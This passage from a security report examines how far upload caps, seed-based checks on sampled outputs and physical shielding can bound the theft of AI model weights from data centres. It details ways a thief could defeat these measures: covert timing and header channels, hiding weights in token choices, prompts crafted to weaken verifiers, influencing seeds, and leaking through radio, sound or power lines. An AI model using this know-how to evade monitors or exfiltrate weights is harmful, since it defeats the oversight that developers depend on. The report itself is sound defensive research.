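A monitor that counts only the contents of messages can still miss information sent through their timing. If a hacked server can delay each message by any of 1,024 distinguishable intervals, its choice of interval carries ten uncounted bits. In Greenblatt's design, a typical message holds ten tokens for each of 128 customers, which would let a thief send a little over 100 bits at his optimistic rate, so the delays would add nearly a tenth. He expected defenders to be able to make such channels negligible, but warned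 that they might have to keep hackers out of both the monitors and the computers operating the cable.

The labels on messages, called headers, cause a similar problem. Standard internet headers take up at least 320 bits, about three times as much as the contents of one of these messages, and a thief could hide data in some of those bits. Greenblatt assumed that the company would write its own network protocol, with headers of 8 or 16 bits.

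A slow theft also gives the defender other options. Greenblatt suggested regularly shuffling the order of the model's internal units, which leaves its answers unchanged but alters where each weight sits in the file. Pieces stolen before and after a shuffle would not fit together unless the thief found a way to undo the shuffle. The thief would have to either do extra work on the hacked servers, and risk being noticed, or send data faster.

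Hackers inside the servers could still use the model without stealing it. Greenblatt thought this would cause huge problems, but considered it much less serious than losing the weights. The hackers could also use the company's chips to train a smaller model that imitates the original and is quicker to send out. Greenblatt thought this would be hard to hide because it would occupy many chips for a long time.

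Greenblatt gave the proposal about a 25% chance of cheaply ensuring that nobody could extract the weights without breaching the building's physical security. He thought there was about a 60% chance that compressing answers and restricting uploads would at least be a useful line of defence. These are personal guesses. He is not a security expert, and no specialist had reviewed the post.

### Who has adopted a cap

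In May 2025 Anthropic announced that it had put "preliminary" egress bandwidth controls around the systems that hold its weights, but it did not publish a rate. They were among more than 100 security controls introduced for its ASL-3 standard, first applied to Claude Opus 4. The bandwidth controls also help detect theft, since unusually heavy outgoing traffic may be a sign of it, and security systems can then block that traffic. Anthropic expected the limits to eventually become low enough that even an attacker who had otherwise penetrated its systems deeply would find it very difficult to copy the weights out before being detected.

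This claim is about the likelihood of catching the thief. It could become a leakage bound if Anthropic stated a rate and showed that the cap covered every path. The company has started to identify those paths, because setting up the controls forced it to work out how data leaves its internal systems. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the controls as experimental and excludes from the standard's scope state hackers who specifically target the company and insiders with access to the weights.

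The same document presents the controls as a step towards air-gapped networks, which have no connection to the outside world. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) describes a plan to build a small mock-up of the company's research systems, with isolated networks and a few limited remote connections, to learn how much they would slow staff down. In May 2026 the company doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) reports that by October it had built prototypes and begun running real workloads in them, and that it planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. It had not focused on corresponding physical security.

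The public roadmap gives no figure for lost productivity or for any limit on outgoing data, and Anthropic withholds some details to avoid helping attackers. That precaution is sensible, but an outsider can't rely on a bound without knowing what it is.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft (version 0.1) from the task force that Thiergart co-leads, is the most ambitious plan for a cap so far. It proposes an air-gapped network that may link several buildings through encrypted connections. Inside it are "weight enclaves", which are separate networks for every system that handles the weights directly. These differ from the enclaves that cloud companies sell. Each weight enclave occupies a single site and runs only software that the developer has tested and signed. Hardware at its boundary limits how fast data can flow out.

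The draft's main use case is a developer close to automating its own AI research, whose model would earn more from internal work than from customers. This developer would have less reason to send answers outside. It could reduce the traffic further, for example, by stripping out the model's intermediate reasoning before an answer leaves, or by sending only a high-level plan for an experiment and letting a less capable model outside the enclave carry it out.

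The draft sets no number for the limit. It tells organisations to choose one that makes theft infeasible "within acceptable time scales", given the size of the model and the attackers they expect, and it lists the specific thresholds among its open questions. A limit of about 51 kilobits per second would make a two-terabyte model take at least ten years to steal, assuming that the thief needs the whole file. An organisation has to choose a size, a period and a rate before it can state a leakage bound.

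The draft's overview, though, describes the limit as "preventing weight exfiltration even if other security measures fail". That is an absolute guarantee, which a rate limit can't provide. A cap of 51 kilobits per second delays the theft of a two-terabyte model for ten years but doesn't prevent it after that. The cap also doesn't help if the search at the door fails. The detailed specification is more careful, calling the cap a hard limit that "bounds exfiltration risk" when other defences fail. Even that bound applies only to data leaving through the capped connections, and only if the hardware works as intended.

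### What a cap costs

The cap applies to the developer as well as the thief. If a thief would need ten years to send out a two-terabyte model, its developer would need ten years to send it to another data centre over the same connection. This seriously hinders training one model at several sites, because the sites have to keep exchanging updates that can be as large as the model. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that such training may be infeasible under their rules. They offer one speculative alternative, in which the sites swap updates once a day on encrypted drives.

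Developers also copy checkpoints, the versions of a model saved during training, between locations. Under the draft, they must use encrypted physical media to move anything too large for the cap. They then depend on couriers and on encryption keys short enough to leak in minutes. Greenblatt similarly suggested that if a company trains a model in one building and runs it in another, staff could carry the weights across once.

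Researchers would have to change how they work. Greenblatt suggested a middle zone beside the inner data centre, where approved staff could use the model heavily without their data reaching the outside world. When a model writes several drafts and picks the best, only the chosen draft would need to leave. But software that later refers to a rejected draft would have to store it inside and keep track of it, which adds complexity.

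Images and video are much harder to fit under a cap than text. At 51 kilobits per second and 1.4 bits per token, a facility could send about 36,000 tokens of text a second. A one-megabyte image would take more than two and a half minutes, so the facility could send only about 550 a day. An hour of video at five megabits per second would take about four days. Raising the cap to accommodate images or video would speed up a theft by the same factor. Greenblatt's estimates cover only text. The SL5 draft requires other controls wherever a model is not much larger than the output it has to send.

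## How far can checking a model's outputs lower the leakage rate?

A cap on outgoing data has to be high enough to let all the customers' answers through, so a thief who controls the servers can try to send weights in place of answers. In November 2025, Rinberg, who led the study on compressing answers, and a largely different group of colleagues published a way to limit this, which they have since revised. Their method would rerun a random share of the answers on a separate computer to check whether the model would have written them.

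By one calculation for a single model, a thief who wanted to stay unnoticed could use less than 0.5% of the outgoing text, so a theft that would take one day at full speed would take more than 200 days. The calculation works because language models are almost perfectly repeatable, even though their answers seem random.

### Why the same seed gives almost the same answer

At each position in an answer, a language model calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A separate step, called sampling, then picks a token at random using those probabilities. Computers generate the random numbers for this step from a starting number called the seed, and the same seed always produces the same sequence. Anyone who has the model, the customer's question and the seed can therefore repeat the sampling.

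Suppose the model gives three tokens probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. One common sampling method assigns the first token the range from 0 to 0.6, the second the range from 0.6 to 0.9, and the third the range from 0.9 to 1. The computer uses the seed to generate a random number between 0 and 1, then picks the token whose range contains it. If the number is 0.72, it picks the second token, and a rerun with the same seed should pick that token again.

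A rerun can still differ because chips round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a different total. A computer that keeps only three significant digits would round 1,000 plus 4 back to 1,000, so adding 4 twice would still give 1,000. If it added the two 4s first, it would round 1,000 plus 8 to 1,010. AI chips keep more digits, but the order in which they add numbers depends on the type of chip, the software and how many requests they are handling at that moment. Some models also send each token through only a few of their components, and a tiny rounding difference can change which ones.

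Rounding might move the first boundary on the line from 0.6 to 0.601. That changes the choice only if the random number falls between those two values, so a random number of 0.72 gives the same choice either way.

*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens. With a shared seed, the rerun matched more than 98% of the original tokens exactly, and where it differed there were typically only two or three candidates. The two teams overlap, so this is not an independent check on Rinberg's work. Even text that looks random is repeatable. One of Rinberg's colleagues asked Llama 3.3 70B ten times to add one more number to a list of 99 random numbers, with the sampler always taking the most likely token, and got only two different answers.

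Outputs from commercial services seem to be noisier than those from models run in a laboratory. Rinberg's team sent OpenAI's 4o-mini the same prompt 1,000 times with the same seed, and about 5% of the points in the resulting tree of answers branched. When they repeated the test with an 8-billion-weight Llama model on their own machines, only 0.2% did. Both figures come from a single prompt.

### How the check works

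The customer-facing server records each question and answer, the seed, and the versions of the model and software. A separate verification server rechecks a random sample of these records with a trusted copy of the model. It reads the recorded answer and computes which token the seed should have produced at each position, given the text before it. It doesn't generate a new answer to compare, because a single different token would change the text after it. The server can check all the positions at once, which gives three to five times the throughput of generating an answer.

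The server then estimates how likely it is that rounding alone produced each recorded token. In the example above, the random number was 0.72. If the record shows the first token, rounding must have moved a boundary from 0.6 to 0.72. That shift is far too large, so the server flags the token, even though it was the most probable of the three and would have looked natural to a reader.

Checking only whether a model's output is plausible can't detect a well-hidden message. Cryptographers proved in 2002 that, if ordinary cryptography works at all, someone can hide a message in text so that no practical test of the text will reveal it. The amount they can hide depends on how unpredictable the text is to the checker. A checker who knows the random seed used to sample the text can predict nearly all of it, which leaves very little room for a hidden message.

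Karvonen and colleagues demonstrated the advantage with a different kind of cheating, in which a company secretly runs a cheaper version of the model it advertises. When the company adjusted the randomness of the sampling to compensate, a standard test of how probable the text was did barely better than chance, but the seed-based test still detected the substitution.

In principle, a developer could go further and require a cryptographic proof that the server ran the model correctly. But Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that takes about 44 minutes to produce such a proof for one token from a 7-billion-weight model.

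The verification server needs to check only a small sample. If 1% of answers have been tampered with, a random sample of 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of 12,460 has the same chance of including at least 100. Stealing slowly doesn't help the thief much, because the number of altered answers that get checked depends on how many there are in total. If each altered answer carried two kilobytes, stealing a one-terabyte model would take 500 million of them. A server that checked one answer in 10,000 would check about 50,000 of these, whether the theft took a week or a decade. Rinberg's team estimated that one checking chip for about every 200,000 chips serving customers would be enough.

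### What the theorems establish

To turn this into a bound, Rinberg's team modeled the theft as a game. The attacker, who controls the server, receives the seed for one answer and a random string of n bits, which stands in for part of the weights. The attacker then writes any answer of up to ℓ tokens. If the checker flags it, the attacker loses. Otherwise the answer goes to an accomplice outside, and the attacker wins if the accomplice recovers all n bits.

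An accomplice who guessed blindly would succeed with probability 2⁻ⁿ. A checker is secure if the attacker can do hardly any better than that:

Pr(attacker wins) − 2⁻ⁿ ≤ ε

where ε is a small number. The checker must also flag no more than a stated fraction of honest answers, called α.

Their most general result, Theorem 5.1, concerns a checker with a threshold of τ bits per token. It passes an answer only if honest rounding would produce that answer, from that seed, with a probability of at least 2^(−ℓτ). Probabilities can't add up to more than 1, so at most 2^(ℓτ) different answers can pass. An attacker who has to choose from a list of that length can convey at most

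ℓ × τ bits

and the attacker's advantage over guessing, ε, is at most (2^(ℓτ) − 1) ÷ 2ⁿ. With a threshold of 0.1 bits per token, for example, an unflagged answer of 500 tokens carries no more than 50 bits. If the secret string were 60 bits long, the attacker would have less than one chance in 1,000 of getting it out in that answer.

The proof only counts the answers that can pass, so it holds however clever the attacker is. It also holds if the accomplice knows the seed. It therefore gives a leakage bound in the full sense, provided the game's assumptions are true.

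Theorem 5.1 is much less helpful about false alarms. If V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, it limits the fraction of honest answers flagged to

α ≤ (V ÷ 2^τ)^ℓ

The theorem's limit on the false alarm rate is below 1 only if the threshold is higher than log₂ V. A token can carry at most log₂ V bits, so the limit on leakage is meaningless at such a threshold. The theorem therefore never gives a useful limit on both leakage and false alarms at the same threshold. Only measurement can show whether a developer can keep both rates low.

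Theorem 5.3 gives a tighter bound by assuming more. It treats most positions in an answer as forced, with only one token that the checker will accept, and a fraction p of them as open, with q acceptable tokens each. The bound is

(p + δ) × log₂ q bits per token

where δ is a small margin for an attacker who looks for answers with more than the usual share of open positions. Based on their experiments, Rinberg's team suggest that about 2% of positions are open, with two choices each. Since log₂ 2 is 1, this gives about 0.02 bits per token, or 10 bits in an answer of 500 tokens.

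This bound applies only if the accomplice does not have the seed and the seed is too long for an answer to reveal. Each random number must also depend on the tokens already chosen, and the attacker must have too little time to try many alternatives. The theorem also assumes that open positions occur independently. Rinberg's team acknowledge that an attacker might find prompts that produce more open positions.

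Theorem 5.2 adds the condition that the attacker must commit to each token before receiving the random number for the next. The team present it as a stronger bound than Theorem 5.3, but the formula they print is

log₂ q − h(1 − p) − (1 − p) × log₂(q − 1)

where h is the binary entropy function, a standard measure of the uncertainty in a yes-or-no outcome. With the same values it gives about 0.86 bits per token, more than 40 times as much as Theorem 5.3 allows.

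The paper's appendix suggests that the mistake comes from applying a formula for a channel that changes symbols into different ones at a given rate. If there are two symbols and the channel swaps 98% of them, the message is still easy to read, because the receiver can swap them all back. But a forced position replaces the attacker's symbol with a random one, which is right half the time. The channel then swaps 49% of the symbols, not 98%, and the same formula gives about 0.0003 bits per token. This would fit the claim that the bound is the stronger of the two. The paper does not make this correction, so 0.02 is the safer figure to use.

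### What the experiment measured

Rinberg's team tested four open models with between 3 and 30 billion weights. They had each model answer 500 prompts from a public collection of chatbot conversations, using up to 500 tokens per answer. Without attempting a theft, they counted how many tokens the checker would have accepted at each position and calculated the most information a thief could have conveyed by choosing among them. A position carries no information if the checker accepts only one token, one bit if it accepts two, and three bits if it accepts eight.

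With the largest model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, about 0.1% of honest tokens got the worst possible likelihood score. Treating every token with that score as evidence of theft would cause too many false alarms, while ignoring them all would let a thief choose tokens freely. The team therefore added a second test based on how highly the model ranked the token before any random number was used. An unlikely token in the model's top eight, for example, counts only as suspicious, and a thief can convey no more than three bits by choosing among eight. An unlikely token ranked lower counts as dangerous.

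With both tests, the information a thief could send through Qwen3-30B-A3B's outputs fell to less than 0.5% of the theoretical maximum, while the checker wrongly flagged fewer than 0.01% of honest tokens. If a service sends out a terabyte of text a day, the thief could use at most about five gigabytes of it, so stealing a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days.

At roughly 17 bits per token, 0.5% of a token's information is about 0.085 bits. That is about four times the 0.02 bits from Theorem 5.3, so the real checker leaves more room for leakage than the simplified model suggests. Prompts of 4,000 to 12,000 tokens made the results slightly worse.

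The claimed 200-fold improvement is accurate but exaggerates the check's practical benefit, because it assumes that the thief would otherwise fill every token with stolen data. That would turn the answers into gibberish, which a much simpler filter could catch. A thief who had to write natural text could send only as much data as the text's unpredictability allows. In their compression study, Rinberg's other group put this limit at roughly 1.4 bits per token for ordinary conversations. The seed-based check lowers the leakage rate by a factor of about 16 compared with a filter that forces the thief to write natural text.

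At a false-alarm rate of 0.01% per token, nearly 5% of honest 500-token answers would contain at least one flagged token. No security team could investigate all of those, so it would have to add up flags by customer, by machine or over time, and respond only to unusual totals. The paper deliberately leaves open how to do this, because a defender can't know in advance how a thief will spread out the theft. Its leakage figure partly allows for this by counting every honest token that the checker calls dangerous as if it carried the full 17 bits.

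### Hostile prompts

All 500 prompts were ordinary, although the attackers the team describes include outsiders who choose their own prompts. Kezins (2026), in *Adversarial Entropy Inflation Against Gumbel-Based Inference Verification*, repeated the measurement on six models and found slowdowns of 146 to 254 times with ordinary prompts, but only 60 to 118 times with prompts designed to weaken the check.

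The table shows what these results would mean for a one-terabyte model with a terabyte of daily traffic, and for Greenblatt's imagined GPT-6, with its 100 terabytes of weights.

| Measurement | Slowdown | One-terabyte model | Greenblatt's GPT-6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | None | 1 day | About six weeks |
| Rinberg's team, ordinary prompts | Over 200 times | Over 200 days | About 24 years |
| Kezins, ordinary prompts | 146 to 254 times | 146 to 254 days | 18 to 31 years |
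| Kezins, hostile prompts | 60 to 118 times | 60 to 118 days | 7 to 14 years |

Kezins's paper is a short, single-author preprint that used 150 prompts of each kind. But it is the only outside test of the method so far, and it broadly confirms the original result for ordinary traffic. The lowest figure in each range comes from a Qwen model with 30 billion weights, the same size as the model that produced the original headline result. Since a thief would choose the prompts that work best, a developer stating a bound today should use 60 instead of 200, and should expect better attacks to lower that figure further. Kezins recommends adjusting the checker's tolerance to the text being checked instead of setting it once from ordinary traffic.

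If the thief first compressed the weights 16-fold, the low end of the range Brown and colleagues reported, 200 days would shrink to less than two weeks and 60 days to less than four days.

### What the bound takes for granted

The theorems cover only the choice of tokens. They assume that nothing leaks through side channels, including message timing, and that every outgoing message answers a genuine request. Rinberg's team says their method can't protect weights on its own, because a thief could also target backups, encryption keys or developers' computers.

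Within that scope, the method also requires complete and accurate records. Otherwise, hackers could send any data in an unlogged answer, or log an innocent answer and send a different one. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes placing taps on every cable to compute a fingerprint of all the data passing through, so that an auditor could later check a record against what was sent.

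The verification server must also be free of tampering, and a thief who has taken over one set of servers may well try to take over another. The verification server is easier to defend, though, because it doesn't need to be fast and has to send out little more than the result of each check. It can therefore run simple code on an almost isolated machine. Its choice of which answers to check must also stay secret, because a thief who knew it could put stolen data in the others.

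The paper's main description of the attacker lets outsiders choose seeds, but according to its appendix the guarantees "degrade sharply" if an attacker can influence the randomness. The appendix must be right, because a thief who can pick the seed can influence the answer without breaking any of the checker's rules. A developer would therefore have to generate the seeds itself. But Karvonen and colleagues want companies to let customers set the seed, so that customers of open models can check they are getting the model they paid for. A company that did both would have to keep the two services separate.

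Checking a sample also detects theft without preventing it. The 0.5% limit applies only to a covert adversary, who is trying not to trip the alarm. A foreign hacker who doesn't expect to be prosecuted could fill every answer with weights until somebody stopped the traffic. If the security team took an hour to react, about 42 gigabytes would have leaked, or 4% of a one-terabyte model.

A developer could avoid this by holding back every answer until the verification server has approved it, and having the model write a new answer whenever one fails. Checking has three to five times the throughput of writing, so this might add a fifth to a third to the computing needed and delay answers to customers. An egress limit, which restricts how much a thief can take before anyone reacts, is a less burdensome precaution.

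### Removing the noise

A thief can gain from choosing tokens only because the checker allows for rounding differences. A reader of the team's online summary asked why they didn't eliminate those differences. Engineers at Thinking Machines Lab have shown that this is possible, using software that always adds numbers in the same order on a given type of chip. The checker could then require an exact match, so only one token would be acceptable at each position. The choice of tokens would carry no information, and there would be no tolerance to exploit with hostile prompts.

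Even this would not guarantee zero leakage from the facility, because the developer would still need trustworthy records, trustworthy seeds and a server to do the checking. Rinberg's team put the extra computing at about 60%, far more than the almost-zero increase predicted for repeatable calculation in the essay on side channels. Both sets of servers would also need the same kind of chip, which is difficult for a company that buys whatever chips it can get.

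An easier option is to keep the noise but allow less choice between tokens. When several tokens are nearly tied, the model could always pick the one that comes first alphabetically, and the checker could apply the same rule. Rinberg's team suggested this but did not test it.

Otherwise, developers have to decide how much variation to accept as honest. Karvonen and colleagues ran three models in nine different setups and collected about a million tokens from each. When the checking chip matched the original, their test could detect small changes to how the model ran. When they pooled results from two generations of Nvidia chips, the largest model's honest variation grew enough to hide the smallest change they had made. They excluded one popular program for running models from their honest baseline because its results differed from the others by about as much as those of a setup they were trying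 to catch. A company that runs a model on many kinds of hardware would need a more tolerant checker, which would allow faster leakage.

### Prospects for adoption

Developers may have a more immediate reason than theft to install such a check. Karvonen and colleagues note that a bug at Anthropic went undetected for weeks. It prevented the most likely tokens from being chosen, so Claude sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. Their test can detect faults of this kind, and can also detect within 300 tokens, almost without error, that a company has cut costs by storing each weight in only four bits.

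Keri Warr, a co-author of both papers, works at Anthropic. Rinberg's team thank another colleague for lessons from implementing the scheme "in real-world settings", but they don't say where it was implemented or how well it worked. Neither paper tested speculative decoding, a common way to speed up a model by having a smaller one draft its answers. Some versions accept any draft token that is likely enough, which would give a thief more tokens to choose from.

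Other researchers have begun to adapt the idea for agreements between parties that don't trust each other's hardware. Petrie and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration*, propose sending all of a facility's traffic through a device that records it in encrypted form. The verifier would then pick outputs at random, and the prover would have to show that a permitted calculation predicts them well. The amount of information the calculation can't predict is an upper limit on how much hidden information the outputs could carry. Kezins argues that this design has the same weakness to hostile prompts.

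## How much can leave a data centre outside its monitored cables?

Upload caps and output checks both assume that every path out of the building runs through a monitored cable, because they can't limit or inspect data that leaves another way. Their designers mostly leave it to others to ensure this. Cankaya and colleagues, who designed the taps that fingerprint a data centre's traffic, assume that physical monitoring forces all of it through their device, and they exclude hidden transmitters from their scope. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) similarly makes network taps conditional on verified limits on side channels. In *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Guo and Tomlinson (2026) cover computing and storage but leave the building, power, cooling, supply chain and staff to a separate initiative.

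MIRI's May 2026 study of side channels tries to fill this gap. It is a three-week survey of published research, with no prototype tests, and it treats a leak of single-digit kilobits per second as acceptable.

Its main purpose is to stop a state from using AI chips in secret. A few kilobits per second is far too slow for separate groups of chips to train a model together. But at the 1.4 bits per token that Rinberg's compression study measured, 5 kilobits per second could carry about 3,600 tokens a second, so the limit wouldn't stop anyone from sending out the written results of secret work.

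### Signal, noise and bandwidth

Whatever carries a hidden signal, the receiver has to pick it out from noise. The Shannon–Hartley theorem gives the highest rate at which this can be done reliably:

C = B × log₂(1 + S ÷ N)

C is the channel capacity in bits per second. B is the bandwidth, the width in hertz of the available frequency range. S and N are the signal power and noise power at the receiver. When the two are equal, the logarithm is 1, so a band one gigahertz (a billion hertz) wide can carry up to a billion bits per second.

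Engineers measure such ratios in decibels. Every 10 decibels is a factor of ten, so a signal 20 decibels below the noise has a hundredth of its power. Suppose a defender wants to hold the one-gigahertz band to 1 kilobit per second. Then

log₂(1 + S ÷ N) = 1,000 ÷ 1,000,000,000 = 0.000001

S ÷ N = 2^0.000001 − 1 ≈ 0.0000007

The signal has to be about 1.4 million times weaker than the noise, or roughly 62 decibels below it. For a limit of 5 kilobits per second, it would have to be about 55 decibels below the noise.

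Putting all the signal's power into a narrow slice of the band lets a thief beat this limit only if the noise is uneven, because a thief can send much faster in a part of the band that the noise doesn't cover. If the noise is spread evenly, a slice one megahertz wide contains a thousandth of the noise's power, so the signal is only 32 decibels below the noise. But the slice also has a thousandth of the bandwidth, so the capacity is still 1 kilobit per second.

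According to MIRI, some enclosures that meet a US National Security Agency specification weaken radio signals by 100 decibels across a wide range of frequencies. That leaves 38 decibels to spare if the signal starts out as strong as the noise. If a hidden transmitter's signal starts 50 decibels above the noise, it leaves the enclosure 50 decibels below the noise and can still carry about 14 kilobits per second. Reaching 100 decibels would also be hard for an enclosure around AI racks, because it needs openings for air, water, power and optical cables.

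### What researchers have measured

The table lists the fastest measurements MIRI cites for each kind of channel. The last column shows how long the 70-billion-weight model, at one byte per weight, would take to leak at that rate.

| Channel | Fastest measured rate | Conditions | Time to send the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio | 300 kilobits per second | Point-blank range | 22 days |
| Sound in air | 800 kilobits per second | 0.7 metres | 8 days |
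| Sound in solids | 17 megabits per second | 6 centimetres of steel | 9 hours |
| Sound in water | 4 megabits per second | Layers of steel, water and steel | 39 hours |
| Power lines | 1 kilobit per second | Software alone, no added equipment | 18 years |
| Slow magnetic fields | 100 bits per second | 1 millimetre of aluminium | 177 years |
| Hidden optical fibre | No measurement cited | | |

The first four rates are all at least 60 times as fast as 5 kilobits per second. They are only what particular equipment achieved, so each channel's capacity is higher.

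However, the tests covered short distances. The radio signal came from ordinary memory chips and fell to 100 kilobits per second through 15 centimetres of concrete. From a computer in a standard metal case, it reached only about three metres. The fastest sound signal in air fell to 180 kilobits per second at six metres. In the water test, sound crossed the layers rather than travelling along a pipe, which is the route out of a building. The measurements are therefore clearer evidence of what could pass between neighbouring racks than of what could reach somebody outside the fence.

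Only estimates exist for some channels. Household adapters already send several megabits per second through power lines, so the 1 kilobit in the table is a poor guide to what an owner could send by hiding equipment in the wiring. MIRI expects megabits per second from hidden fibre, which is thinner than a millimetre and could run inside almost any solid object. It also expects hundreds of kilobits per second from voltage signals in cooling water, but says nobody has independently checked the calculation.

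### Defences and what they change in the formula

Enclosures reduce S, the strength of the signal. In theory, a millimetre of steel weakens a radio signal at the frequency of those memory chips by more than 1,200 decibels, so anything that escapes will come through the doors, vents and cable openings. MIRI's example design puts thin sheet metal around a pod (eight racks that work together) and runs the pipes and cables through passages with at least two right-angled bends. Additional metal between the racks blocks strong signals over short distances.

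Other barriers weaken the signals that metal sheets don't stop. Air gaps between racks, with soft mounts underneath, keep vibrations from spreading through solid parts. If the cooling water falls through air inside a transparent tank, the gap interrupts sound travelling through the water, and the tank would expose a cable hidden in the pipe. Grounding the pipes and the water suppresses voltage signals.

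Filters mainly reduce B, the bandwidth. A power filter passes the slowly alternating current that the servers need and weakens higher frequencies. But commercial filters typically pass frequencies in the kilohertz range, because a tighter filter would waste power. A band 10 kilohertz wide can carry 10 kilobits per second if signal and noise are equally strong, and about 67 kilobits per second if the signal is 100 times stronger. The 64 filtered power cables of a pod in MIRI's example could therefore together leak between 640 kilobits and 4.3 megabits per second.

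Optical cables need a different kind of filter. Light can carry extra information in its polarisation or in wavelengths that a monitor doesn't measure. The verifier can remove this information with its own converter, which reads the data from the incoming light and sends it on as new light. A pod used only to answer customers' requests would need a handful of converters, while one used for training could need hundreds.

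Jamming raises the noise, N, which has to be unpredictable or the receiver could subtract it. MIRI expects that jamming combined with sensors could bring each power cable down to tens of bits per second. Limiting each cable to 50 bits per second would require a signal about 25 decibels below the noise. At that rate, all 64 cables together would leak 3.2 kilobits per second, which is most of a 5-kilobit allowance for the pod.

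A thief can overcome jamming by transmitting more loudly. Raising the power a thousandfold would increase the one-gigahertz channel's rate from 1 kilobit to about 1 megabit per second. Sensors limit the signal power S by making a loud signal risky to send, but they have to detect it through the jamming. MIRI borrows two solutions from electronic warfare. The verifier can pause the jammer without warning and listen, which works especially well for sound because it travels slowly. It can also leave the jammer on and have the sensor subtract the noise, which the verifier knows because it generated it. Experimenters with ordinary radios have reduced their own noise by 39 decibels this way, a factor of about 8,000.

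Inspection also limits S, because inspectors can remove the best transmitters and receivers. An ultrasonic transmitter has no legitimate use in an AI server and must be exposed to the air to work well, so it is hard to hide. A device buried inside a normal-looking component is much harder to find. Inspectors can X-ray components or take apart a random sample, but MIRI is unsure whether this would favour the inspectors or the people hiding the device.

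The S in MIRI's bound is therefore the strongest signal that an owner could send without getting caught. The formula comes from physics, but the value of S depends on the sensors, the inspectors and how much the owner fears detection. The bound holds against a covert adversary, but an owner who doesn't mind being discovered can exceed it until somebody intervenes.

Cankaya, who carried out the survey, acknowledges in his later working paper that an owner can also build a copy of the defences and practise evading them in secret. MIRI suggests keeping the sensors' full sensitivity secret, so that an owner could never be sure that a method that worked on the copy would work on the real system.

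### The state of testing

Cankaya's working paper still lists basic tests as open work. The remaining work includes demonstrating jamming on real hardware, together with sensors that can pick up signals through it, and developing filters and enclosures that factories could mass-produce. The paper also leaves open whether a team of attackers could run secret work on monitored chips and get the results out.

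The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues relies instead on TEMPEST, a long-established set of US government standards for preventing equipment from leaking secrets through its emissions. It calls for radio shielding and power conditioning, preferably built in from the start, and shielded racks for the systems that handle weights. It also bans wireless devices from the protected areas.

These methods have a longer record than MIRI's combination, but Cankaya considers rooms of that grade unsuitable for rapid deployment across many data centres. Existing methods also mostly assume that the people inside want to keep the information secret, whereas in an agreement between rival states, the building's owner may be trying to get information out.

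Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes an 18-month project that would test some of this. The company plans to fit verification equipment to two working servers with 16 Nvidia H100 chips between them. The government-funded institute that hosts the servers would control the attacks, which include side channels and physical tampering. The results would be public even if the defences failed.

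The project's stated targets cover power measurements, chip location, network traffic and software flaws, but not a leakage rate for side channels. Lucid Computing says it will bound and measure side channels without eliminating them, and acknowledges that nobody has solved scaling from two servers to 100,000 chips. It also cites a progress report by Amodo that rates physical security and audits for AI verification as not on track.

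### What the defences would cost

MIRI estimates that the parts would cost between $35,000 and $150,000 per pod. At $4 million per rack, that is about 0.1 to 0.5% of the price of the eight racks inside. The estimate is unfinished and assumes mass production for data centres worldwide. Power filters are the biggest uncertainty, because manufacturers now make them mostly by hand and to order. For the low end of the range, MIRI added up the prices of a filter's main components and doubled the total to allow for assembly and testing.

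By comparison, Cankaya puts the upfront cost of tapping the links to the outside world at less than 0.01% of the cost of the data centre in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*. The two percentages have different bases, but closing the paths around the cables would probably cost far more than monitoring them.

The parts estimate leaves out guards, inspectors and server downtime during inspections. Destructive inspection would be especially expensive, because taking apart ten racks could destroy $40 million of hardware, enough to buy the parts for more than 260 pods even at the high end of MIRI's range. The optical converters for a pod used in training could also cost several percent as much as its servers.

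A low cost for parts is therefore good evidence that materials would not prevent adoption, but it is a poor guide to the cost of running a secure facility. Trained staff would have to guard the equipment for as long as the agreement lasted, because a filter or jammer is useless once somebody has bypassed it.

### Is the list of channels complete?

The bound also depends on having found every channel. MIRI claims that the number of independent physical channels is finite and that a defender can cover them all. It calls this a strong claim and invites objections. One obvious objection is Lampson's doubt that every covert channel can ever be found.

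MIRI's claim is easier to defend than a list of every possible attack, because it concerns the physical carriers of information: light and radio, sound, electric currents, and objects that people carry. The field's famous surprises came from getting more information out of these carriers than people had expected, not from new ones. In 1985 Wim van Eck showed that someone outside a building could reconstruct the image on a computer screen from its radio emissions. Researchers later recovered encryption keys from the sounds a computer made, and in 2020 a team watched a light bulb through a telescope and reconstructed speech from tiny changes in its brightness.

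The light-bulb attack also shows why a complete list of carriers isn't enough. Speech reached the bulb as sound and left as light, so soundproof walls would not have stopped the attack in a room with a window. A defender has to consider every place where one kind of signal can turn into another. The list also doesn't identify the pipes, bolts and cable trays in a particular building, so a designer can have a good defence against sound in solids and still overlook a bracket that connects a rack to a wall.

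MIRI also deliberately leaves slow magnetic fields, heat, radioactivity and gravitational waves out of its defences, arguing that their frequencies are too low to carry much data. Measurements support this for magnetic fields. One experiment sent 40 bits per second through a metal cage to a receiver 1.5 metres away, and purpose-built coils reached 100 bits per second through thin aluminium.

But capacity depends on signal strength as well as bandwidth. A band only 200 hertz wide would have a capacity of nearly 2 kilobits per second, about 40% of a 5-kilobit-per-second allowance, if the signal were 1,000 times as strong as the noise. None of the measured magnetic signals comes close to that strength, but a designer who promises a bound has to show that such a strong signal couldn't escape, or include its capacity in the total.

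### Many small leaks

MIRI's target of a few kilobits per second applies to what passes in and out of a rack or pod, and its estimate of more than three years for a theft assumes only one such leak. A large data centre has many pods. If each holds a copy of the model to answer customers, a thief could have 100 pods each send a different hundredth of the file. At 5 kilobits per second each, they would leak 500 kilobits per second in total:

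560 billion bits ÷ 500,000 bits per second = 1.12 million seconds

With 100 leaking pods, the 70-billion-weight model would leave in about 13 days instead of three and a half years, and a two-terabyte model would leave in about a year instead of a century. A site with 100,000 chips would have about 174 pods if each rack held 72 chips. If all 174 pods leaked, the 70-billion-weight model would leave in about a week.

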